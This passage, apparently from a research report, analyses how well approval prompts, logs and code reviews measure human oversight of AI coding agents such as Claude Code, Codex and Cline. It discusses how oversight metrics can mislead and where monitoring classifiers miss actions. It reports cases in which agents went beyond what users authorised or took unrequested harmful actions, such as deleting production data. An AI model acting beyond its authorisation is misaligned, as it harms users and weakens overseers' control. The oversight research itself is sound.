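| 1 | Read `billing.js` | accept | `config` | – | yes |
| 2 | Edit `billing.js` | accept | `user_temporary` | 48 s | yes |
| 3 | Write `refund.sql` | accept | `config` | – | yes |
| 4 | Run the tests | accept | `user_permanent` | 3 s | yes |
| 5 | Run the tests again | accept | `config` | – | yes |
| 6 | Run `refund.sql` on the live database | accept | `user_temporary` | 2 s | yes |
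| 7 | Overwrite the shared branch | reject | `user_reject` | 21 s | – |
| 8 | Upload to a new branch | accept | `user_temporary` | 4 s | yes |

The developer answered five prompts and approved four, so the approval rate was 80% and the override rate was 20%. Counting all eight decisions would give an acceptance rate of 88%, but three of the seven acceptances involved no prompt.

The commands also let a researcher label each action's stakes. If actions 6, 7 and 8 are high-stakes because they affect a live database or code that others use, the gate rate is 100% for those three and 40% for the five routine actions. With Claude Code's default logging, actions 4 to 8 would all appear as "Bash", so the researcher could not calculate either rate.

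The catch rate can't be calculated from the log, even with every setting on. Suppose `refund.sql` refunds some customers twice. The log still records action 6 as successful, because the database ran the command as written. The log also doesn't show whether the developer was right to refuse action 7.

Claude Code's traces measure the time spent waiting for a decision, which is the longest the developer can have spent reading at the prompt. The two-second wait before action 6 suggests an unexamined approval but doesn't prove it, because the developer may have already checked every line of `refund.sql` in an editor. The developer may have spent the 48 seconds before action 2 reading carefully or away from the desk. Claude Code also has a metric for active time, which excludes idle periods, but it doesn't attribute that time to particular actions.

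The log also doesn't make clear why action 3 needed no prompt. At action 2, the developer may have approved a single edit or all edits for the session, and `user_temporary` covers both. If the developer approved all edits, the agent could write the refund script without asking again. The prompt at action 6 then showed the command to run the script, but not necessarily the script's contents. A researcher who looked only at action 6 would conclude that the approval prompt had worked, even though the developer might never have seen those contents.

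If the script is long, recovering its full text takes another setting. With command logging on, `tool_result` cuts individual values at 512 characters. If the company also records tool content, traces can hold about 60 KB by default.

Comparing the `tool_decision` and `tool_result` events can reveal one kind of override, in which a script or surrounding application rewrites an action while approving it. `tool_decision` contains the action as the agent proposed it, so if the action was rewritten, `tool_result` contains different values. The difference shows that something changed the action, but not whether a person was involved.

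### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

The source field means something different in non-interactive runs, such as a scheduled overnight Claude Code job. In an interactive session, an action that matches a saved "don't ask again" rule has the source `config`. In a non-interactive run, according to Anthropic, every later match has the source `user_permanent`, as if the user had just answered. Actions that match session-wide approvals or personal deny rules are also recorded as if the user had just answered.

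If a developer saves a rule that allows test commands and a nightly job later runs 200 of them, the log will record 200 user approvals even though the developer was asleep. Pooling these with interactive sessions could push the approval rate close to 100% and would overstate how much people reviewed. Researchers should separate the two kinds of session before calculating anything, or at least leave out non-interactive runs.

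Missing events can bias the figures too. At least one user has reported non-interactive runs that produced `tool_result` events but no `tool_decision` events. `tool_result` events include the source of the decision, but the software writes them only for actions that ran. An approval rate calculated from them alone is always 100% because they leave out every rejection. A company can check whether its log records denials by running a job with one action that its rules deny.

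Claude Code logs a user-instruction event even when it starts a turn on its own, so a count of these events overstates how often a person directed the work.

Records may also fail to show which person was involved. When people call Claude from a shared channel through Claude Tag, it works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns against using the user fields to identify who asked. For sessions that connect with a direct API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the records identify the installation and session but not a Claude account. To compare individual reviewers in those settings, the company using Claude has to attach identities itself.

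### How the other products compare

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is the closest of these products to a business agent platform. Its decision events resemble Claude Code's but add the permission mode and, in auto mode, the classifier's verdict. Anthropic lists four verdicts: allow, block, no usable verdict, and unavailable, meaning the check could not run or finish. Cowork denies the action in the last two cases, so a count of denials includes actions that were never classified as dangerous. Some failed checks also appear as "block".

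Cowork gives all these decisions the source `config`, so the verdict distinguishes a classifier's decision from a standing rule. Cowork's documentation refers readers to Claude Code's documentation for the full meaning of the verdicts, which suggests that recent versions of Claude Code record verdicts too.

Codex records whether each decision was an approval or a denial, and whether it came from the configuration or the user, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. On 19 March 2026, a change to *codex-otel*, the part of Codex that produces this telemetry, added a separate label for approvals by the automated reviewer. Comparisons of Codex logs from before and after that date need to allow for the change.

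Codex also sends anonymous usage counts to OpenAI unless the customer turns them off. These include the outcome of approval requests, broken down by tool, but not the command itself. The documented fields also don't identify who answered. With these counts alone, OpenAI could calculate an approval rate for shell commands but could not tell whether people had approved a test run or a deletion.

The automated reviewer leaves a fuller record. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes entries in the Codex app with a status such as "Approved", "Denied" or "Timed out", sometimes with a risk level and an assessment of whether the user had authorised the action. Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's machine by default. The risk level is useful as a first label for an action's stakes, but it exists only for actions that reached the reviewer, and it comes from the same reviewer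 whose decisions a researcher may want to check.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry. The retry goes back to the automated reviewer, which takes the approval into account but may still deny the action. If it does, a record of only the final outcome would not show that a person had approved the action. Codex also interrupts the agent automatically after three consecutive denials, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. These interruptions should not be counted as human overrides.

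Cline's records are simpler. Its *OpenTelemetry Events Reference* lists an event for each tool use, with a yes-or-no field for auto-approval. The field doesn't show whether the approval came from a standing rule or from a mode that approves everything, although a separate event records when someone switches that mode on or off. A sample query headed "Tool approval rates" calculates the share of tool uses that were auto-approved, which is almost the opposite of a human approval rate.

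Cline records some things that Claude Code doesn't. It logs accepted and rejected file edits with the number of lines involved, user intervention while a terminal command is running, and restores of a project to an earlier checkpoint. A restore may mean that someone found a mistake after approving it, and so may count towards the end-to-end catch rate, but it may also mean that the developer preferred another approach. Cline replaces commands and file paths with hashes, codes that are the same whenever the text is the same but don't reveal it. An analyst can therefore count how often a command ran but can't tell how dangerous it was.

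The documentation for these products covers the missing pieces as follows:

| | Claude Code | Cowork | Codex | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | Wait for a decision, in beta traces | No field described | No field described | No field described |
| What the person was shown | Command and description, if enabled; not the screen itself | Tool inputs, if enabled | No copy of the prompt described | Hashes only |
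| Stakes | Type of program, in traces | Name of the classifier's rule, if enabled | Risk level for some automated reviews | None |
| Later outcome | Whether the action ran; commit identifier, if enabled | Whether the action ran | Whether the action ran; count of undos | Whether the action ran; checkpoint restores |
| Automated reviewer's decision | Probably, in recent versions | Four verdicts | Separate source label, review status and transcripts | None described |

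None of these products is documented as recording whether a person read or understood the action. The type of program is also a weak guide to the stakes, since Claude Code's traces have the same category for a command that displays a project's history and one that overwrites it.

Companies can fill some of the gaps themselves. Anthropic lets them run their own script whenever an action needs a permission decision, and another when auto mode denies an action. Such a script could save the full request and label its stakes before anyone knows how the action turned out.

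So far, the published uses of these logs have been more practical. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI security agent that reads Codex logs after an alert to work out what the user and Codex were trying to do. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks an action or asks for approval. AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* explains how to send Codex metrics, including those on approvals, to ready-made dashboards. Both uses depend on what happened to each action and don't require knowing how carefully anyone read it.

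### Reviews on code-hosting sites

Much of the checking happens later, when the agent's work becomes a pull request. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, records each submitted review with the reviewer's account, the time, any comments, the version of the code and a verdict, such as approval or a request for changes. It doesn't publish how long the reviewer had the code open. Reviewers can mark files as viewed, but GitHub's programming interface returns those marks only to the reviewer who made them.

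Someone may have read a pull request carefully even if GitHub shows no review. An agent that runs on a developer's computer often opens pull requests under the developer's account, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. The developer may therefore have read every line but have no way to record an approval. A colleague may also have looked through the change on a video call, or commented in the general discussion, which GitHub stores separately from reviews. Researchers can report that these pull requests have no recorded review, but not that nobody reviewed them.

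It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of counting human attention where there was none, because a review record may come from a bot, and a person may approve work without examining it.

Claude Code's logs can sometimes link a developer's work with the agent to the later review on GitHub. When command logging is on, the logs include the identifier of each commit (a saved set of changes) the agent makes, and the same identifier appears in the pull request unless someone rewrites the history first. A company could then find that a change with no recorded review on GitHub had gone through several minutes of prompts and corrections on the developer's machine.

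### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for specified uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the logging requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the specified uses and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, but a coding agent isn't high-risk simply because it can run commands.

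Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring after the system is on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that develop the systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, usually at least six months. Claude Code deletes local session transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that relied on them for a high-risk system would have to extend that period or store the records elsewhere.

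Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

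The EU AI Act's logging rules don't require evidence that human oversight is working. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but doesn't list the fields they must contain, and it doesn't mention reading time or what the overseer saw. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other features against a database from a distance. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. With some exceptions, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log must identify these people but doesn't have to show how closely they examined the match.

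A log that meets these requirements could still provide indirect evidence. If a recruiter confirms an agent's rankings of 400 applicants one at a time in ten minutes, the timestamps show an average of 1.5 seconds each, too little time to read an application. If the recruiter confirms all 400 with one click, the log may contain a single approval and no information about pace. The Act doesn't require providers to record the decisions separately, so a regulator's ability to detect the problem would depend on how the provider designed the confirmation button.

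## What companies' usage data show

A company that exports these logs sees only its own sessions. The makers of agents can compare millions of users, and the fullest published figures of this kind come from Anthropic. Its February 2026 study of agent autonomy used data from Claude Code and from its public API, through which other companies' software calls Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, see when people stopped the agent and compare new users with experienced ones. The API covers a wider range of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next. It therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls at random and had Claude judge each from its context, such as the conversation up to that point.

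The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, before Claude Code had auto mode, so auto-approved actions in this study usually ran without review by a person or a model.

### Auto-approval and interruptions among experienced users

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

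Anthropic bases its view that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them on these two trends. The trends are consistent with that view, but also with much of the work going unmonitored. The Decoder pointed out in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in. Some of those users were watching and saw nothing wrong, but others were probably not watching.

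The rise in interruptions may also partly reflect longer turns, which give people more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when they seemed to be an expert. If prompts from new and experienced users of Claude Code also led to 5 and 12 actions, 5 interruptions per 100 turns would be 1 per 100 actions for new users, and 9 per 100 turns would be 0.75 per 100 actions for experienced users, which is a quarter lower. This is only an illustration, because knowing a task well isn't the same as having used the product for a long time. But it shows that the February figures aren't enough to tell whether experienced users check more of what the agent does.

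The two groups also contain different people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. The experienced group excludes people who gave up on the agent because they disliked what it did unsupervised. Auto-approval may have increased partly because these people left and partly because users changed a default that asked them to approve each action.

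A count of interruptions includes many that have little to do with oversight. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5%, the user had changed their mind about the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have done that.

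Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

Some decisions reach a person because the agent stops and asks. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. These questions can direct attention to important decisions that no approval gate would have held for review. Anthropic warns, however, that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

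### Human involvement across Anthropic's customers

In the API sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 67% for the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding previously unknown security flaws without help.

Complexity and stakes are different things, so a drop in checking on complex tasks doesn't show that people check less as the stakes rise. An agent writing a compiler in an isolated test environment is doing a complex task that can hardly hurt anyone. Changing one digit in an online shop's price file is simple but could cost the shop thousands of dollars in an afternoon. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the drop, neither of which has much to do with how much harm a task could do. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately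 from experienced users, who allow the agent more independence.

Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For example, the text might include a user's message that the agent was only moderating. The figures can also miss human review, since a customer may have people check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

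"Involved" also covers much more than reviewing an action. Anthropic's definition has to work across thousands of unfamiliar systems, and a person steering a conversation can count as involved without seeing the command the agent is about to run. The 73% therefore can't be used as a gate rate, meaning the share of actions that waited for someone's decision.

Only 0.8% of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The proportion is low partly because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks. If an agent edits files 124 times and then emails a customer, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but everyone who gives it that task is exposed to the risk. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, which involves many small, repeated edits.

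Anthropic's post doesn't report what share of irreversible actions a person checked, the figure that matters most for judging whether people review higher-stakes actions more often. The overall figure of 73% doesn't answer this, because irreversible actions are so rare that the total would be almost the same whether a person was involved in all of them or none.

Anthropic does plot its risk scores against autonomy, which Claude also scored from 1 to 10. It grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged both scores. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it appears to be operating independently. Some of the clusters it lists are:

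| Type of action | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

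Most of the clusters are low-risk. A few are both high-risk and highly autonomous, but many of those may be tests. Anthropic believes that much of the apparent data theft came from security evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

The averages can also hide the actions that most need review. If 990 calls in a cluster score 1 for risk and 10 calls score 10, the mean is 1.09, and the cluster appears at the safe end of the plot. Anthropic also drops clusters with too few calls or customers. This removes unusual uses, some of which may be dangerous.

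More importantly, the plot doesn't show whether people review risky actions. An agent that chooses every step of a task itself would get a high autonomy score, even if it waits for someone to approve each one. An agent can also follow explicit instructions exactly while nobody watches. A plot of risk against the share of actions that a person approved would be much more useful, although Anthropic would need information from its customers to produce it.

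### Why people approve 97% of prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The rejection rate had therefore fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%, but Anthropic did not give the number of prompts or explain the difference in either post. Users may have become less careful, the models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users answering prompts may have changed after auto mode appeared.

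Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans but often click through prompts by reflex. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful reviewers would approve those too, so the high approval rate for prompts may not reflect inattention.

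The rejection rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate:

catch rate at prompts ≤ share of prompts rejected ÷ share of prompts that are wrong

Whether the 97% approval rate is alarming depends on how many prompts were for wrong actions. If 10% were, users who rejected 3% of prompts could have stopped at most 30% of the wrong actions. If only 1% were, users could have stopped all of them and also rejected some harmless actions because they wanted something done differently.

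Automated reviewers give a rough idea of how often actions warrant blocking, since they examine every action they receive with the same scrutiny. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, the automated reviewer approved 713 of 720 actions, or 99%. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the equivalent in Cursor, an AI code editor, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, a quick first-stage filter flagged only 8.5% of the harmless calls, even though it was instructed to err on the side of blocking. A slower second stage cleared most of those, leaving 0.4% of the harmless calls wrongly blocked.

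These percentages show that a 97% approval rate is unremarkable for a reviewer that looks at everything, so that rate alone is very weak evidence that people aren't reading. The percentages aren't error rates, because the reviewers make mistakes, their makers tuned them to avoid unnecessary blocks, and the products send them different kinds of action.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is ambiguous in a different way. A plan is a draft, and sending it back is the normal way to ask for changes. If each version has a 39% chance of rejection, users send back an average of 0.64 versions for every one they approve (0.39 ÷ 0.61), which seems like ordinary editing. Many users also see a plan because they chose plan mode, so they already intended to read it. Plans also give users more to object to. A plan to rewrite the checkout page can be safe and still not be what the developer wanted, whereas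 few people would object to a command that lists a folder.

Anthropic's June study offers some support for the idea that people concentrate on plans. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A model read the transcripts to determine who made each decision. These percentages don't measure review, since someone who lets Claude choose the commands may still read every one before approving it.

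Most prompts are harmless, which could explain most or even all of the gap between 3% and 39%. People may well be inattentive too, but these figures don't measure how inattentive they are. Anthropic could make this clearer by publishing approval rates and waiting times separately for high-stakes and routine prompts. If users took two seconds over both and rejected both equally often, it would be hard to argue that they were adjusting their attention to the stakes. A more direct test is to show people actions already known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

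### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

The approval rate covers only actions that still produce a prompt, and many Claude Code users have reduced how many prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at least once used bypassPermissions mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

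Many of the allow rules were very broad. Anthropic states that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad; in the second, about 24% of active users did.

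A rule this broad saves the user from a stream of dull prompts and also removes the one they would have wanted to see.

The effect on the approval rate can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, each has 20 actions that would trigger a prompt in Manual mode. If 25 of the sessions run in bypassPermissions mode, 500 of the 2,000 actions run with practically no prompts. If allow rules cover half of the rest, people see 750 prompts and, at the August rate, reject about 22 of them. The logged rejection rate would be 3%, but people would have rejected only about 1% of the 2,000 actions.

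Allow rules should lower the approval rate over time, because they remove prompts that users were happy to approve and leave a more mixed set. But the rate rose between March and August, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

Some people check more when the stakes are higher. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but approves actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Before auto mode existed, he had built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not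 to approve emails and Slack messages.

Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples provide little evidence about typical practice. But they show that people can direct their attention by choosing a mode before the work starts, a choice that approval rates don't measure.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared what went wrong under manual approval and under auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source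 code 10.

Anthropic found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that had a severity of at least 7, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested, and the company concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

The comparison concerns real harm in real work, but it can't support that conclusion by itself because users choose their own mode. The Gusto engineer shows how that choice could distort the result. Suppose that serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems, whichever mode is on, and in no others. If 63% of the flagged manual sessions touch production and only 24% of the auto mode ones do, the rates come out at exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would have prevented no harm, and its rate would be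 lower only because fewer of its flagged sessions touched production.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's post doesn't report how many sessions in each mode were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm would be slightly lower with manual approval, at 63 per 100,000 sessions compared with 72 in auto mode. The data also exclude accounts that didn't opt in to sharing, and companies with especially sensitive systems may be more likely to decline.

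Some of the bias could instead understate auto mode's advantage, because the comparison is per session. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions also contain more actions, each session has more opportunities to go wrong.

It is also unclear whether a person approved any particular harmful action in the "manually approved" group. A session in Manual mode can include commands that an allow rule let through without review, whereas auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from actions that no one saw, in which case the fault would lie with the system that decides which actions need approval.

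The comparison does show that serious harm occurs in sessions that use manual approval. Measuring the effect of the mode would require assigning it at random, or at least comparing all sessions before and after a change that users didn't choose. Anthropic created a reasonable opportunity for this in August, when it changed the default for individual and Team plans but temporarily kept the old one for Enterprise customers. The analysis would need to include people who had set their own default, grouped by their plan, because excluding them would bring back the selection problem.

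Anthropic's commercial interest in agents that stop less often is also relevant to the comparison. The company published it in the announcement of auto mode as the default, where it also claimed that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

Anthropic was more cautious in its March post. The classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and the post said that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression". With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they left out mistakes that everyone overlooked. The August post compares auto mode with the average user, which is a lower standard, because a classifier could easily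 be safer than a typical user and still worse than a careful one.

### What other companies have published

Few published figures can be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, have published usage data on coding agents, but none of the reports described here includes the share of prompts that people approve or reject.

OpenAI comes closest. In its snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox, which would be a gate rate of 7.2% in manual mode. These included network requests that the sandbox blocked, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the automated reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks what people would allow, but the test doesn't show whether people were right to allow it or whether the reviewer would also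 refuse what people refuse. OpenAI tracks how often users override the reviewer, according to the same post, but doesn't publish the figure.

Codex's gate rate can't be compared directly with Claude Code's either, since Claude Code in Manual mode asks about most file edits and Codex asks only about those outside certain folders. Fewer prompts in Codex may reflect the limits its sandbox places on the agent.

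Cursor counts how often the agent interrupts the user, the reverse of what Anthropic counts. Gomes and McPeak report that in Cursor's Auto-review mode, the agent interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked. That is a large reduction in friction, but the figures don't show how users respond when the agent asks them something.

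The largest dataset covers GitHub Copilot. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The agent initiated 87% of the calls to the language model, and the other 13% followed directly from a user's message. Of about 775 million tool calls, 17% ran a command in a terminal. This is an average of roughly 41 commands per user that week, though heavy users account for far more than their share.

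Liu and colleagues were studying how to run the computing infrastructure efficiently, so their data include the name of each tool, how long it ran and whether it succeeded, but not the command. The only human intervention recorded is whether the user cancelled a turn, which Liu and colleagues use only to help predict how long a session will stay idle. In sessions with more than one turn, a median of 80% of the time passed while the agent waited for the user's next message. Users must have spent some of that time reading the agent's work and some of it on other things.

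*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) is Microsoft's study of its own engineers' use of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool in early 2026. It covers who adopted the tools and how their output changed, but not how they checked the agents' actions.

Copilot's business customers can collect some usage figures themselves. Datadog, a monitoring company, lists "acceptance rates" among the Copilot metrics it gathers, but these are for code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types. Accepting a completion inserts text into a file the developer is already looking at, while approving an agent's command can change a live system. Copilot's acceptance rate and Claude Code's 97% therefore measure different decisions and shouldn't be compared directly.

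## What public code reviews and shared session logs show

Anyone can read a public software project's pull requests, the comments on them and the names of the people who approved them, which are records that companies keep private. Most of the research on how people review agents' code uses a single dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. For 33,596 of these, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's rough measure of popularity), it also includes comments and reviews.

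This smaller set runs from late 2024 to the summer of 2025, so the agents in it were much weaker than today's. A few projects also dominate it. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that 22 repositories supplied half of the pull requests. One of the 22, mochi, supplied 8,913, while the median repository in the set supplied two.

### How much agent-written code no person reviews

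In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of the 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 23%, which leaves 16% with any sign of human participation. That 16% excludes pull requests that a person approved without writing anything, because the researchers counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed.

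*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a far less alarming figure. On average, a project merged 34.5% of its agent-written changes with no human review, compared with 30.5% of its human-written changes. The study sampled 3,000 public repositories in which both agents and people had opened pull requests, with histories up to February 2026.

The 61% isn't the right number to compare with 34.5%, because it leaves out pull requests that only an AI reviewed. The comparable figure from Duma and colleagues is 84%. Both studies also report other versions of the same share:

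| Pull requests with no human review | Agent-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests in the AIDev subset | 84% | – | Duma and colleagues |
| All pull requests, only in repositories with both kinds | 70% | 69% | Duma and colleagues |
| Merged pull requests, average of each project's rate | 34.5% | 30.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Merged pull requests, all projects pooled, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% | Agarwal and colleagues |
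| Merged pull requests, median project in each month | near 0% | near 0% | Agarwal and colleagues |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. Duma and colleagues count every pull request, including those left open or closed without merging. Merged pull requests are the better denominator for judging oversight, because an unreviewed change can't harm the project if nobody merges it.

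The unreviewed share also depends on whether it is calculated across changes or across projects. In a hypothetical example, one heavily automated project merges 900 agent-written changes and reviews none, while nine small projects each merge 10 and review 9. Pooling all 990 changes gives an unreviewed share of 92%. Averaging the ten projects' rates gives 19%, and the median rate is 10%. The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen change went unreviewed, while the median is a typical project's rate.

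The choice of repositories has a similar effect. In repositories where the dataset contains both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. From the counts, the rate for agent-written pull requests in all the other repositories works out to only 10%. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, the human-written pull requests come from projects with at least 500 stars, and popular projects probably have more people available to review. The low overall figure is therefore due more to where people were using agents than to reviewers ignoring agents' work.

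Timing explains some of the rest, because the AIDev subset ends during the period when projects were reviewing agents' changes least. Agarwal and colleagues found that the pooled share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written changes stayed at about 14%.

How often agent-written code gets independent review depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. In an average project, that developer was the only person to take part in 40.1% of merged agent-written pull requests. Someone else took part in 25.4%, compared with 48.0% of human-written pull requests. If the agent is the author, its user is an independent reviewer, and agent-written code gets independent review more often than human-written code (65.5% against 48.0%). If the agent is a tool, the user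 is checking their own work, and agent-written code gets independent review about half as often as human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

If the question is only whether a person looks at what an agent does, the user should count. But a user who misunderstood the task will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding, and a colleague might not. Some of this participation also involves little review. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written ones.

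Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied much less, from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent-written changes to review by how risky they look. This would explain the order of the rates, since a bad test usually does less damage than a bad bug fix. However, the projects where agents write mostly tests may also be the ones that review least, and these figures don't separate the two explanations.

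### Whether security changes get more scrutiny

Security-related changes offer a more direct test, because a mistake in a login system can expose every user's account. Siddiq and colleagues searched the 33,596 pull requests for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", read the 2,598 matches, and kept 1,293 whose main purpose was security. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 335 and agreed very closely (kappa = 0.91).

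Projects had merged or rejected 1,130 of these security pull requests. They merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the other agent-written pull requests. The median security pull request took 3.92 hours from opening to closing, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the others. Security pull requests also averaged 2.5 comments, while the others averaged 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people scrutinise agents' security work more closely.

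Most of the difference in merge rates comes from size, however. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions:

| Length of description | Security: share of pull requests | Other: share of pull requests | Security: merged | Other: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 11% | 34% | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 14% | 37% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
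| Over 69 words | 75% | 29% | 53.4% | 60.2% |

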